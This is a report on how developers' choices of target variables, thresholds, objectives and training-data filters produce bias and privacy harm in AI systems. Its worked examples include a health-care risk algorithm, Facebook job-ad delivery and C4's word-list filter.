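# How developers' value judgements produce bias and privacy harm in AI systems

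## Where value judgements enter an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces predictions, rankings, decisions, text or images, usually after learning patterns from many examples. Employers use them to sort job applications, lenders use them to score borrowers, and police forces use them to match faces. Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people or groups. Privacy intrusion is collecting, inferring, keeping or disclosing personal information in ways that violate the norms under which people gave it.

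Bias and privacy harm can begin with a mistake, such as a bug or a gap in the records, but they often begin with a value judgement. A value judgement is a decision that ranks some interests, goals or errors above others and that facts alone cannot settle. Developers, the people or organisations that design, train or configure a system, make many of these decisions. Data curators, who select, filter or label the system's training data, make others, often without noticing that there is a decision to make.

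### Eight decisions in one small system

Suppose a secondary school has a few tutoring places and wants software to choose the pupils who need them. Someone has to decide whether the goal is to raise the average mark, get as many pupils as possible to pass, or help those furthest behind, some of whom will fail anyway. Different pupils would get tutoring depending on the goal, and no amount of data about the pupils can show which goal is right.

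Developers then have to turn the goal into a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. School records don't show which pupils need tutoring, but they do show who failed the final exam, and perhaps how teachers rated each pupil. Developers could use either as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A pupil who barely passes after weeks of panic probably needed help, but a model that predicts exam failure will miss her.

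The next choice is which data to use. Ten years of records provide more examples, but pupils from the last two years are more like the current ones. For labels, the school can use exam results as they stand or ask teachers which former pupils tutoring would have helped. If it asks teachers, the model learns their opinions, including any low expectations they held. The developer then picks features, the facts about each pupil used in the prediction. Attendance is an obvious one. Postcode may also improve the predictions, but two pupils with identical marks can then get different scores because of where they live.

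The remaining value judgements concern the threshold (the score above which the system acts), deployment and data retention. The software could allocate places itself or only advise a teacher. The school could delete the scores in July, or keep them to improve next year's model and accept that a sixteen-year-old's teacher may read what the software predicted about her when she was twelve.

*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) summarises an influential account by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who found that bias can enter through the definition of the target variable, the training data, the choice of features, and proxies for membership of a disadvantaged group.

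### Counting errors among ten pupils

The threshold is the easiest of these decisions to put into numbers. In an example group of ten pupils, four will fail without help, and the software gives them scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3. The other six will pass without help, and it gives them scores of 7, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people the system should leave alone, here the six pupils who will pass. The false negative rate is the share missed among people the system should flag, here the four who will fail without help.

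| Software flags scores above | Pupils it flags | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 4 | 5 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 7 | 2 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The scores alone do not determine which row is best. If a wasted hour of tutoring does little harm, a threshold of 2 looks best. But if the school uses the same scores to move pupils into a lower set, a false positive holds back a child who was doing fine, and a threshold of 7 looks much better, even though the model and the pupils have not changed.

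### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were debating the role of value judgements long before anyone built AI systems. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. This is called the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in any inference that goes beyond its evidence. Adapting Rudner's illustration, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson writes in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that engineers who make seat-belt buckles should demand far more confidence in their product than engineers who make buckles for trouser belts. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by adding that, because scientists speak with authority, they must also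 consider how other people will act on what they say.

Johnson extends the argument to machine learning with a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If the program switches on office lights, 75% accuracy is annoying but tolerable. If it keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, its developer should demand near-perfect accuracy. Someone has to judge how serious the errors would be before anyone can call the program accurate enough.

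The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should avoid such value judgements by never accepting or rejecting hypotheses. They should only assign probabilities and leave the decision to others. Defenders of COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, could similarly argue that the program only reports a score and the judge weighs it. Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that announcing a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and that this hypothesis may also be wrong. Those who side with Jeffrey answer that holding a degree of confidence does not mean accepting a hypothesis, and Johnson leaves the disagreement unresolved.

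Her practical reply is harder to rebut. Most machine-learning systems in use go beyond estimating probabilities to classify people and trigger actions. Even when a human makes the final decision, the system's output can influence it, and she cites analyses in which risk scores shifted judges' rulings. Jeffrey's argument, if it works, only moves the value judgement to whoever decides what probability is high enough to act on.

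Johnson also makes a broader argument about the assumptions every learning method needs to choose among the many conclusions that fit any finite set of data. She doubts that accuracy and simplicity, which developers often say are their only reasons for choosing these assumptions, stay free of other value judgements in practice. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at one recommended dose for both sexes. Two decades passed before researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and were driving to work with the drug still in their blood. The trials had ignored average sex differences in metabolism, because treating the male body as the standard case made the science simpler.

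Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers this part of the argument too hasty, because some design choices are made only for accuracy. He discusses a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, by Yann LeCun and colleagues. They built knowledge about shapes into the network so that it would read new digits more accurately. They also measured its errors with a formula that suited their training method mathematically, because a simple count of mistakes would not have worked. The second choice was made for convenience, and Sterkenburg concludes that developers cannot avoid making some choices that the pursuit of truth does not dictate. But choosing a formula for convenience does not rank anyone's interests. The argument from inductive risk, which he reports is generally considered the strongest of this kind, comes much closer to showing that developers rank interests, because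 a developer who decides how many false alarms to tolerate also decides something about the people who will suffer them.

### Kinds of bias, and who answers for them

A value judgement need not produce bias. The field's working definition of bias comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. As *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) restates it, a technology is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. A systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome is therefore not bias, and neither is a single injustice that does not recur.

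Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from institutions, practices and attitudes, whether of society or of an individual designer, and is usually older than the system. The low expectations in the teachers' labels would be a case.
- **Technical bias** arises when designers resolve technical problems, for instance by forcing something qualitative into numbers. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a computerised punch-card ballot with long written instructions, on which less educated voters were more likely to spoil their votes.
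- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when the users or the society around them differ from what the designers assumed. American educational software that rewards competitive play can put children from cultures that prize cooperation at a disadvantage.

These categories can be hard to tell apart. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) applies them to Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects jolts during car journeys and reports them to help a city direct road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so more potholes are reported there. This bias could come from the prior inequality, the app's dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between real and imagined users, and Stinson thinks it is hard to say which.

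Her remedy is to ask separately where in a system the bias sits and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. People who mean well and behave responsibly can still produce a skewed dataset or an unfair model. She borrows Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one ought to have known about. In a 2016 paper, researchers trained a classifier to detect "criminality" in photographs of faces. She calls this negligent because anyone could have read a great deal about the failure of similar attempts in the nineteenth century and about discrimination in criminal justice. The bias in this case lies in the choice of problem, which comes before anyone collects a photograph.

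### Alphabetical order in Toronto

Stinson's best example is from autumn 2020, when, she reports, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet still had no teacher when the others began. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start.

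Surname had become a proxy for ethnicity. Stinson calculates from the 2000 United States census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Alphabetical order did damage in Toronto because it was used to ration something scarce, but the same rule can be harmless in other settings. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall that held the end of the alphabet for a very large mathematics course, about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting did not disadvantage anyone.

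The teacher shortage is well documented. According to TDSB's *Virtual Elementary School Update*, a newsletter from the Toronto District School Board, enrolment in its virtual school grew from 60,000 in early September to more than 77,000 at launch, and on 28 September the board still needed about 95 teachers. The evidence for the surname delay is weaker. The newsletter mentions that classmates might have surnames starting with the same letter, but it describes other sorting rules, and Stinson's account relies on a newspaper report and concerns boards in the area generally. The newsletter does record a different value judgement. Staff grouped children up to grade 4 with others from their home school, entering them by hand one at a time, but dropped this for grades 5 to 8 because it would have taken several more weeks. They chose an earlier start over familiar classmates, though the opposite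 choice would also have been reasonable.

### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Many engineers would blame Toronto's trouble on the names, the shortage or the administrators rather than the rule. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the traditional form of this view, that mathematics is not human, so using it cannot be immoral. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, gave a more careful version on Twitter in June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. He wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and explained that the tool had learned from mostly white faces and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed, and their argument became famous for its bitterness.

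LeCun's view is partly right. When the only problem with a dataset is that it leaves people out, adding them is the right fix, and Stinson agrees. She also grants that arithmetic alone is not oppressive. She uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which is the usual sense in computer science, and part of the disagreement disappears once both sides agree on a definition.

Not all bias comes from the data. In Toronto the children's surnames were correct, so correcting the data could not have removed the bias. LeCun's Senegalese example also seems to show, contrary to his intention, that some bias comes from the method. If the retrained system would make everyone look African, it would still pull every face towards whichever group predominates in its training data. The data determine only which group that is.

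A cleaner test holds the data fixed and changes only the rule. Stinson describes work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters by placing a chosen number of centres as close as possible to the points overall. A council with a complete and accurate map would face a similar problem if it had to place two clinics along one road. Suppose fifty households live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 20. To minimise total travel, the council builds at 0 and 10, and only the two remote households have to travel, 10 kilometres each. Building at 5 and 20 instead would raise the total from 20 kilometres to 500, because the other hundred households would each travel 5 kilometres while the remote pair travelled nowhere. A council that wanted the shortest average trip for the worse-off group would still prefer the second plan, since that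 group's average falls from 10 kilometres to 5.

Many people would still build at 0 and 10, and saving 480 kilometres of travel is a decent reason to do so. But that reason weighs some households against others, and a developer who uses the standard method accepts it by default. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that each group in their own example got a centre.

The British school-leaving grades of 2020 are a similar case with higher stakes. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams, officials used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for any current pupil, however good. Pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, while those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. Past results already reflected class inequality, as a defender of the data-only view could point out. But the records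 covered every school, and capping a pupil's grade at what earlier pupils at the school had achieved was a modelling decision.

Stinson concludes that algorithms can be biased in every relevant sense. This report needs only the narrower conclusion that a rule can rank some interests above others in a way that correcting the data cannot remove. This ranking is a bias when the task makes it unfair. In a field experiment on programmers, researchers have tried to measure how much of the harm comes from developers and how much from data.

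### Privacy and the setting information comes from

A system can treat everyone alike and still invade everyone's privacy. The most widely used account of when this happens comes from Nissenbaum, co-author of the 1996 taxonomy. Her theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy or control over every fact about oneself. A description of a flow must name the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can breach a norm even if the fact stays the same.

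Suppose a pupil tells the school nurse that she missed three weeks because of depression. Few people would object if the nurse, with the pupil's agreement, asked her teachers to relax a deadline. Hardly anyone would defend the school if it sold the record to an insurer. The school's tutoring software is a harder case to judge. Its developer adds the reason for each absence as a feature because it improves the predictions, and teachers who have never met the pupil now see a score that partly reflects what she told the nurse. The information has stayed inside the school and serves her education, but she gave it in confidence and for another purpose. Leaving the reason out may not solve the problem, since a model might infer illness from the pattern of absences alone.

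The theory runs into difficulty when new technology creates information flows that no norm covers yet, or when an established norm is bad. Nissenbaum treats a breach of existing norms as a presumption against the new practice, which its defenders can overturn by showing that the practice serves the setting's own purposes better. The school would have to argue that more accurate tutoring justifies making pupils less willing to talk to the nurse, which is another value judgement. Even so, the theory is specific enough that researchers now test AI agents against it.

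## Choosing what the system predicts or maximises

Schools don't record which pupils need tutoring, so the developers in the earlier example predicted exam failure instead. Most prediction systems start with a similar substitution. A hospital may want to help its sickest patients, or a social network may want to show people adverts they will find useful. The developers look in the available records for a quantity that roughly tracks the aim, then train a model to predict it or build a system to maximise it. If the quantity tracks the aim more closely for some groups than for others, the substitution can harm one group more than another, even if nobody intends it to.

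### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose a clinic can offer extra nursing to its neediest patients. It cannot measure need, but it knows what each patient's care costs, so it uses a model that predicts cost and admits everyone who scores 7 or more. In group A, recorded cost equals need. Patients in group B are just as ill but have more trouble getting time off work for appointments, so their recorded cost is only 0.7 times need.

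| Patient's need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0 (admitted) | 4.9 (refused) |
| 8 | 8.0 (admitted) | 5.6 (refused) |
| 9 | 9.0 (admitted) | 6.3 (refused) |
| 10 | 10.0 (admitted) | 7.0 (admitted) |

Patients in group A qualify at a need of 7, but patients in group B qualify only at 10. The model has made no errors, since it predicted every cost exactly, and training it on more records of the same kind would not change its predictions. Moving the cut-off, which is a separate decision, does not close the gap either. At a cut-off of 5, group A qualifies at a need of 5 and group B at about 7.1.

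A more accurate model can be less fair. Suppose a first version uses patients' diagnoses but nothing that reveals their group. If the groups are equally large and equally ill, it will predict the average cost, 0.85 times need, and admit everyone with a need of about 8.2 or more. Its cost predictions will be too low for group A and too high for group B. The developer then adds postcode, which happens to reveal the group. The predictions become exact, but group A patients are now admitted from a need of 7 and group B patients only from a need of 10. Anyone who tests the model only against recorded cost will see an improvement.

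Researchers call this problem label bias because the fault is in the label, the recorded outcome the model learns from. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased, and one of its test cases is the real algorithm that the clinic imitates.

### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines that algorithm and is the best-documented study of target-variable bias. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted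 and the patients' later medical records, whereas outsiders can usually only guess at how a commercial algorithm works.

The records covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its developers deliberately excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

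Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers used earlier medical studies to estimate that the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

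The algorithm nevertheless predicted its target, cost, well. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the relationship between illness and cost differed by race. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the causes may include difficulties with transport, jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

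Some obvious checks would have missed this bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a count would have shown them as over-represented. Checking whether the scores predicted cost equally well for both groups would have revealed little wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares the scores with patients' health, which requires deciding that health is the programme's purpose.

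#### How far a different target helps

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated swapping white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% share comes from a simulation that swaps patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly present it as the share that would have resulted from replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the change of target separately and found smaller gains. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the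 rest. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost made the model less effective at identifying expensive patients. The patients whom the cost model ranked in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest. This difference matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money, but much less to one that runs it to treat the sickest patients. The manufacturer's decision to predict cost was defensible if the aim was to save money. It was also common. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used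 algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But evidence on these programmes weakens the financial argument, because they work mainly by preventing medical crises and they increase some other spending, such as primary care. Predicting avoidable cost would have matched their effects more closely.

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

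#### After the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients, which confirmed the bias. The researchers then worked with the company on a version that predicts both future cost and flare-ups of chronic conditions. NIHCM, a health-policy foundation, reports that adding the illness prediction cut the bias by 84%. Someone still has to decide how much cost and illness should each count in a combined target, even if no one has to say whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness.

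Researchers have since tried to catch such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tests a tool called AEquity on health-care claims labelled with three possible targets: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. With 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the tool could identify the target that produced the least bias. It can help developers choose among targets they have already thought of and have data on, but it cannot identify a target that nobody recorded.

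Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit of a consequential system should record who selected the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the chosen proxy represents the social goal. They argue that an audit that examines only what happens after the target is chosen can certify an unequal policy. The hospital case supports their argument, because an auditor who accepted cost as the target would have found well-calibrated scores.

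### How an open audience becomes a skewed one

A hospital's algorithm produces a score that someone then acts on. Other systems automatically choose what each person sees, in order to increase some quantity. For social networks, that quantity is often engagement, meaning clicks and other responses. An employer can open a Facebook job ad to every adult in the country and still reach almost only men.

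Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, pieced together the process from the company's documentation:

1. The advertiser supplies text, an image and a link, names an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as the most views or the most clicks.
2. Whenever there is room to show an ad to someone in that audience, Facebook holds an automatic auction among all the ads that include this person.
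3. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. This combines the bid with how well the ad performs in general and how interesting the system expects this particular user to find it. Facebook does not publish the exact formula.
4. A more relevant ad costs less to deliver, so a fixed budget buys more views among the people whom the system expects to respond.

When ad space is auctioned, even a small difference in predicted interest can have a large effect on who sees an ad. Suppose a garage bids £1 per click to advertise for mechanics, and the system predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the ad is worth 3p for a man and 2p for a woman. If the rival ad is worth 2.5p whoever sees it, the garage's ad is shown only to men. This may happen even when the predictions are correct. With equal numbers of men and women, 40% of the people who would have clicked are women, and none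 of them sees the job. In practice, the value of rival ads varies from moment to moment, so the split is rarely that complete.

Prices can skew who sees an ad even when men and women are equally interested in it. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a modest bid will reach mostly men. *Algorithmic Bias?* describes a field test of an ad for careers in science and technology whose targeting was meant to be gender-neutral. Ali and colleagues recount that Facebook delivered such ads to more men than women, although the women who saw them were more likely to click. The researchers who ran the test suspected that women had become too expensive to reach, but they could not separate the effect of price from that of the platform's predictions.

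### Experiments with budgets, pictures and jobs

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on ads to separate the two. They first ran the same ad for the same target audience, changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. A charity with little to spend could therefore reach an audience with a smaller share of women than a large company would with the same ad.

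The researchers next held the budget fixed and varied the content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women, though both could be shown to any American adult. To find out which part of the ad mattered, the researchers reduced each ad to a bare link and then added the parts back. The audience for the bare link was 48% men for bodybuilding and 40% men for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text changed these figures little, but adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew.

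Two further tests make it unlikely that users caused the difference in who saw the ads by clicking on some pictures and ignoring others. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, while men's and women's click rates showed no significant change. In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Among all American users, the invisible "masculine" pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men and the invisible "feminine" ones about 45%, much the same as the visible versions. Since nobody could see the difference, software must have been classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

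Users and advertisers may want this when the product is music. An ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, and few people would call either result an injustice. But the same system also delivers job ads. The researchers advertised eleven occupations with identical budgets and target audiences, using five pictures for each. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. All the ads ran at the same time and faced the same competition, so the price of reaching women could not explain the difference between jobs.

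The findings on race need more caution. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build a target audience in which white and Black voters lived in different parts of the state. They could then infer race from where Facebook delivered the ad. By this measure, the lumber ads went to an audience that was over 70% white, and the taxi-driver ads to one that was 75% Black. But the researchers did not repeat the job ads with the regions swapped, so regional differences in demand for taxi work or forestry could have contributed. They did repeat the housing ads this way, which removes that explanation. Some housing ads still reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was only 51% Black.

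The researchers used a small set of job and housing ads and asked Facebook to optimise them for clicks, so the results cannot show how such ads reach people in general. Men and women also hold different qualifications on average, and the results do not rule out the reasonable defence that an ad system might send lumber jobs to men because they are more likely to be qualified.

In a later study, researchers at the University of Southern California tested that defence. As The Intercept (2021) reported, they advertised pairs of real openings that required roughly the same skills, in fields from software engineering to food delivery. One job in each pair was at a company with disproportionately male staff and the other at a company with disproportionately female staff. More men saw the ads for the disproportionately male companies, and more women saw the ads for the others. Qualifications cannot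 explain this difference, since the paired jobs required roughly the same ones. The system seems to have reproduced each company's existing gender imbalance when choosing who saw its ads.

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the 2019 experimenters, told AlgorithmWatch that the mechanism is "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat. People cannot apply for openings they never see, so acting on the prediction also helps make it come true. Facebook could have maximised clicks on ads for albums and used another rule for job ads. By using one objective for both, it put the advertiser's cheap clicks, and its own revenue from them, above the interest of someone who would have wanted the job but belongs to a group that clicks less often.

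### The complaints against Facebook's job ads

The campaign group Global Witness raised concerns with regulators about how Facebook chooses who sees job ads. In 2021 it advertised real vacancies to Facebook users in the UK. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of the audience for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Facebook also approved test ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55, which the group withdrew before anyone saw them. The company replied that its system is meant to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings.

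In a second round of tests across six countries, 90.9% of those who saw the mechanic ads were men and 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads were women, Ekklesia reported. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist's job. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group specified only that the audience be adults who lived in a country or had recently been there. Facebook requires advertisers to choose an objective, and the group chose the one that seeks people likely to click on the link. Unlike the academic experiments, these tests did not separate the effect of price from that of predicted interest. A complaint of indirect discrimination concerns a neutral-looking practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage, so the unequal result matters more than its exact cause.

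The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted that argument on 18 February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads to users is a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, so Meta, Facebook's parent company, must not discriminate in providing it. The Institute found the Global Witness research enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to disprove. It also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm encourages stereotyping and take measures against it. In the translation quoted by HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, Meta "made prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender" when it showed the vacancies.

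The shift in the burden of proof matters in practice because Meta can look inside its system, while outside researchers had to buy ads and experiment with invisible pictures. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged to the Institute that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Deleting the gender field would not necessarily solve the problem. The hospital algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, and a person's past clicks may be enough to reveal gender. A duty to monitor results therefore goes further than a ban on particular inputs. HRD describes the decision as an order to change the algorithm, although the Institute's document is formally an opinion.

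France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in English in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and that this was indirect discrimination. The regulator recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory and, as NDTV reported, gave them three months to say what they would do. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), and a spokesperson said the company was assessing its options.

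Meta gave a fuller defence in 2023, when it told Global Witness that it does not let advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by gender. That restriction stops employers from excluding women, but it does not prevent a skew that arises after an employer has included everyone, which is what both regulators were asked to judge. Meta has agreed to go further in the United States, where it settled a Justice Department lawsuit by promising to build a system, under court oversight, to reduce the disparities that its algorithms caused in housing ads. The settlement shows that Meta could accept a limit on what its ad system maximises. But it covers only housing ads for American users, so it would not have helped a Dutch woman looking for work as a mechanic.

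### Keeping schools where they were

Ad delivery systems repeat past patterns as a by-product of maximising clicks, but the model that adjusted A-level grades in 2020 was designed to repeat them. With no exams to mark, officials could try to predict each pupil's most likely grade, rely on teachers' assessments, or keep results in line with earlier years. They gave great weight to consistency with earlier years and kept each school's results close to its past ones.

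If a model gives this year's pupils the grades of their predecessors, in rank order, no pupil can get an A* at a school that has never produced one. The grades can also fail to reflect a general improvement, because if the whole year group improves, the pupils' ranks stay the same and so do their grades.

There was a case for adjusting teachers' assessments. Universities compare applicants from different years and schools, and some teachers grade more generously than others, so unadjusted assessments would have rewarded pupils with lenient teachers. Most schools' results also change slowly, so a model based on a school's past results can be fairly accurate on average. But its errors fall on pupils who do much better than earlier pupils at the same school, and there is more room to do so at a school with a weak record than at one where top grades are routine. The model therefore limited the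 grades of gifted pupils at schools with weak records, but not those of equally gifted pupils at schools with a long run of A*s.

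## Selecting, filtering and labelling training data

Once developers have chosen a target, they need examples for the system to learn from. A language model, which learns to write by predicting the next word in a text, may need trillions of words, far more than anyone could read. Data curators therefore write rules that keep some web pages and discard others. For many other systems, developers hire people to label the examples. These rules and labels favour some people's writing and opinions over other people's.

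### From the web to a training set

Most curators start with Common Crawl, a free archive that adds a new snapshot of the web about once a month. An active minority of users writes most of the web's content, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people from rich, educated, Western countries are over-represented in that minority.

Curators then discard most of what they collect. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first pass that blocked 4.6 million web domains and scored each page's address against a hand-picked list of words. Later filters removed about half of the documents because they were not in English, and 24% of the rest because their quality was too low. Curators often borrow lists made for other purposes. The adult-content filter in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022)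 is based on a blocklist that schools use to control pupils' internet access.

Filters for training data can favour some writers, even when they only test for English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) matched 10.3 million websites with their creators' descriptions of themselves, then ran ten common filters on a page from each site. Language detectors removed some English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because the detectors assume that a page uses only one language. A popular set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, but 19% from sites about law.

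### A word list made for a search box

The best-documented filter is the word list used on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. They deleted every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers had wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. Users lose little when a search engine withholds a harmless suggestion, since they can still type the word, but in C4 a match deleted the whole page.

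In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed pages. The list often removed the kind of page it was meant to remove, but in a small sample of removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

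They also used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each document. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining documents were in African American English.

These dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the classifier learned from tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on how confident the classifier was. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for text that the classifier labels African American English. A separate test of grammar supports the direction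 of the finding, since the word list reduced the frequency of every dialect feature measured, such as leaving out "is" in "he running".

### How a quality classifier ranks pages

A word list can reject pages but cannot rank the ones that remain. For that, curators use a quality classifier, which they build in four steps:

1. They choose a reference set of writing they consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.
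2. They draw a random sample of ordinary web pages.
3. They train a classifier to tell the two apart.
4. They score every page in the crawl by how much it looks like the reference set, and usually keep the highest-scoring fraction.

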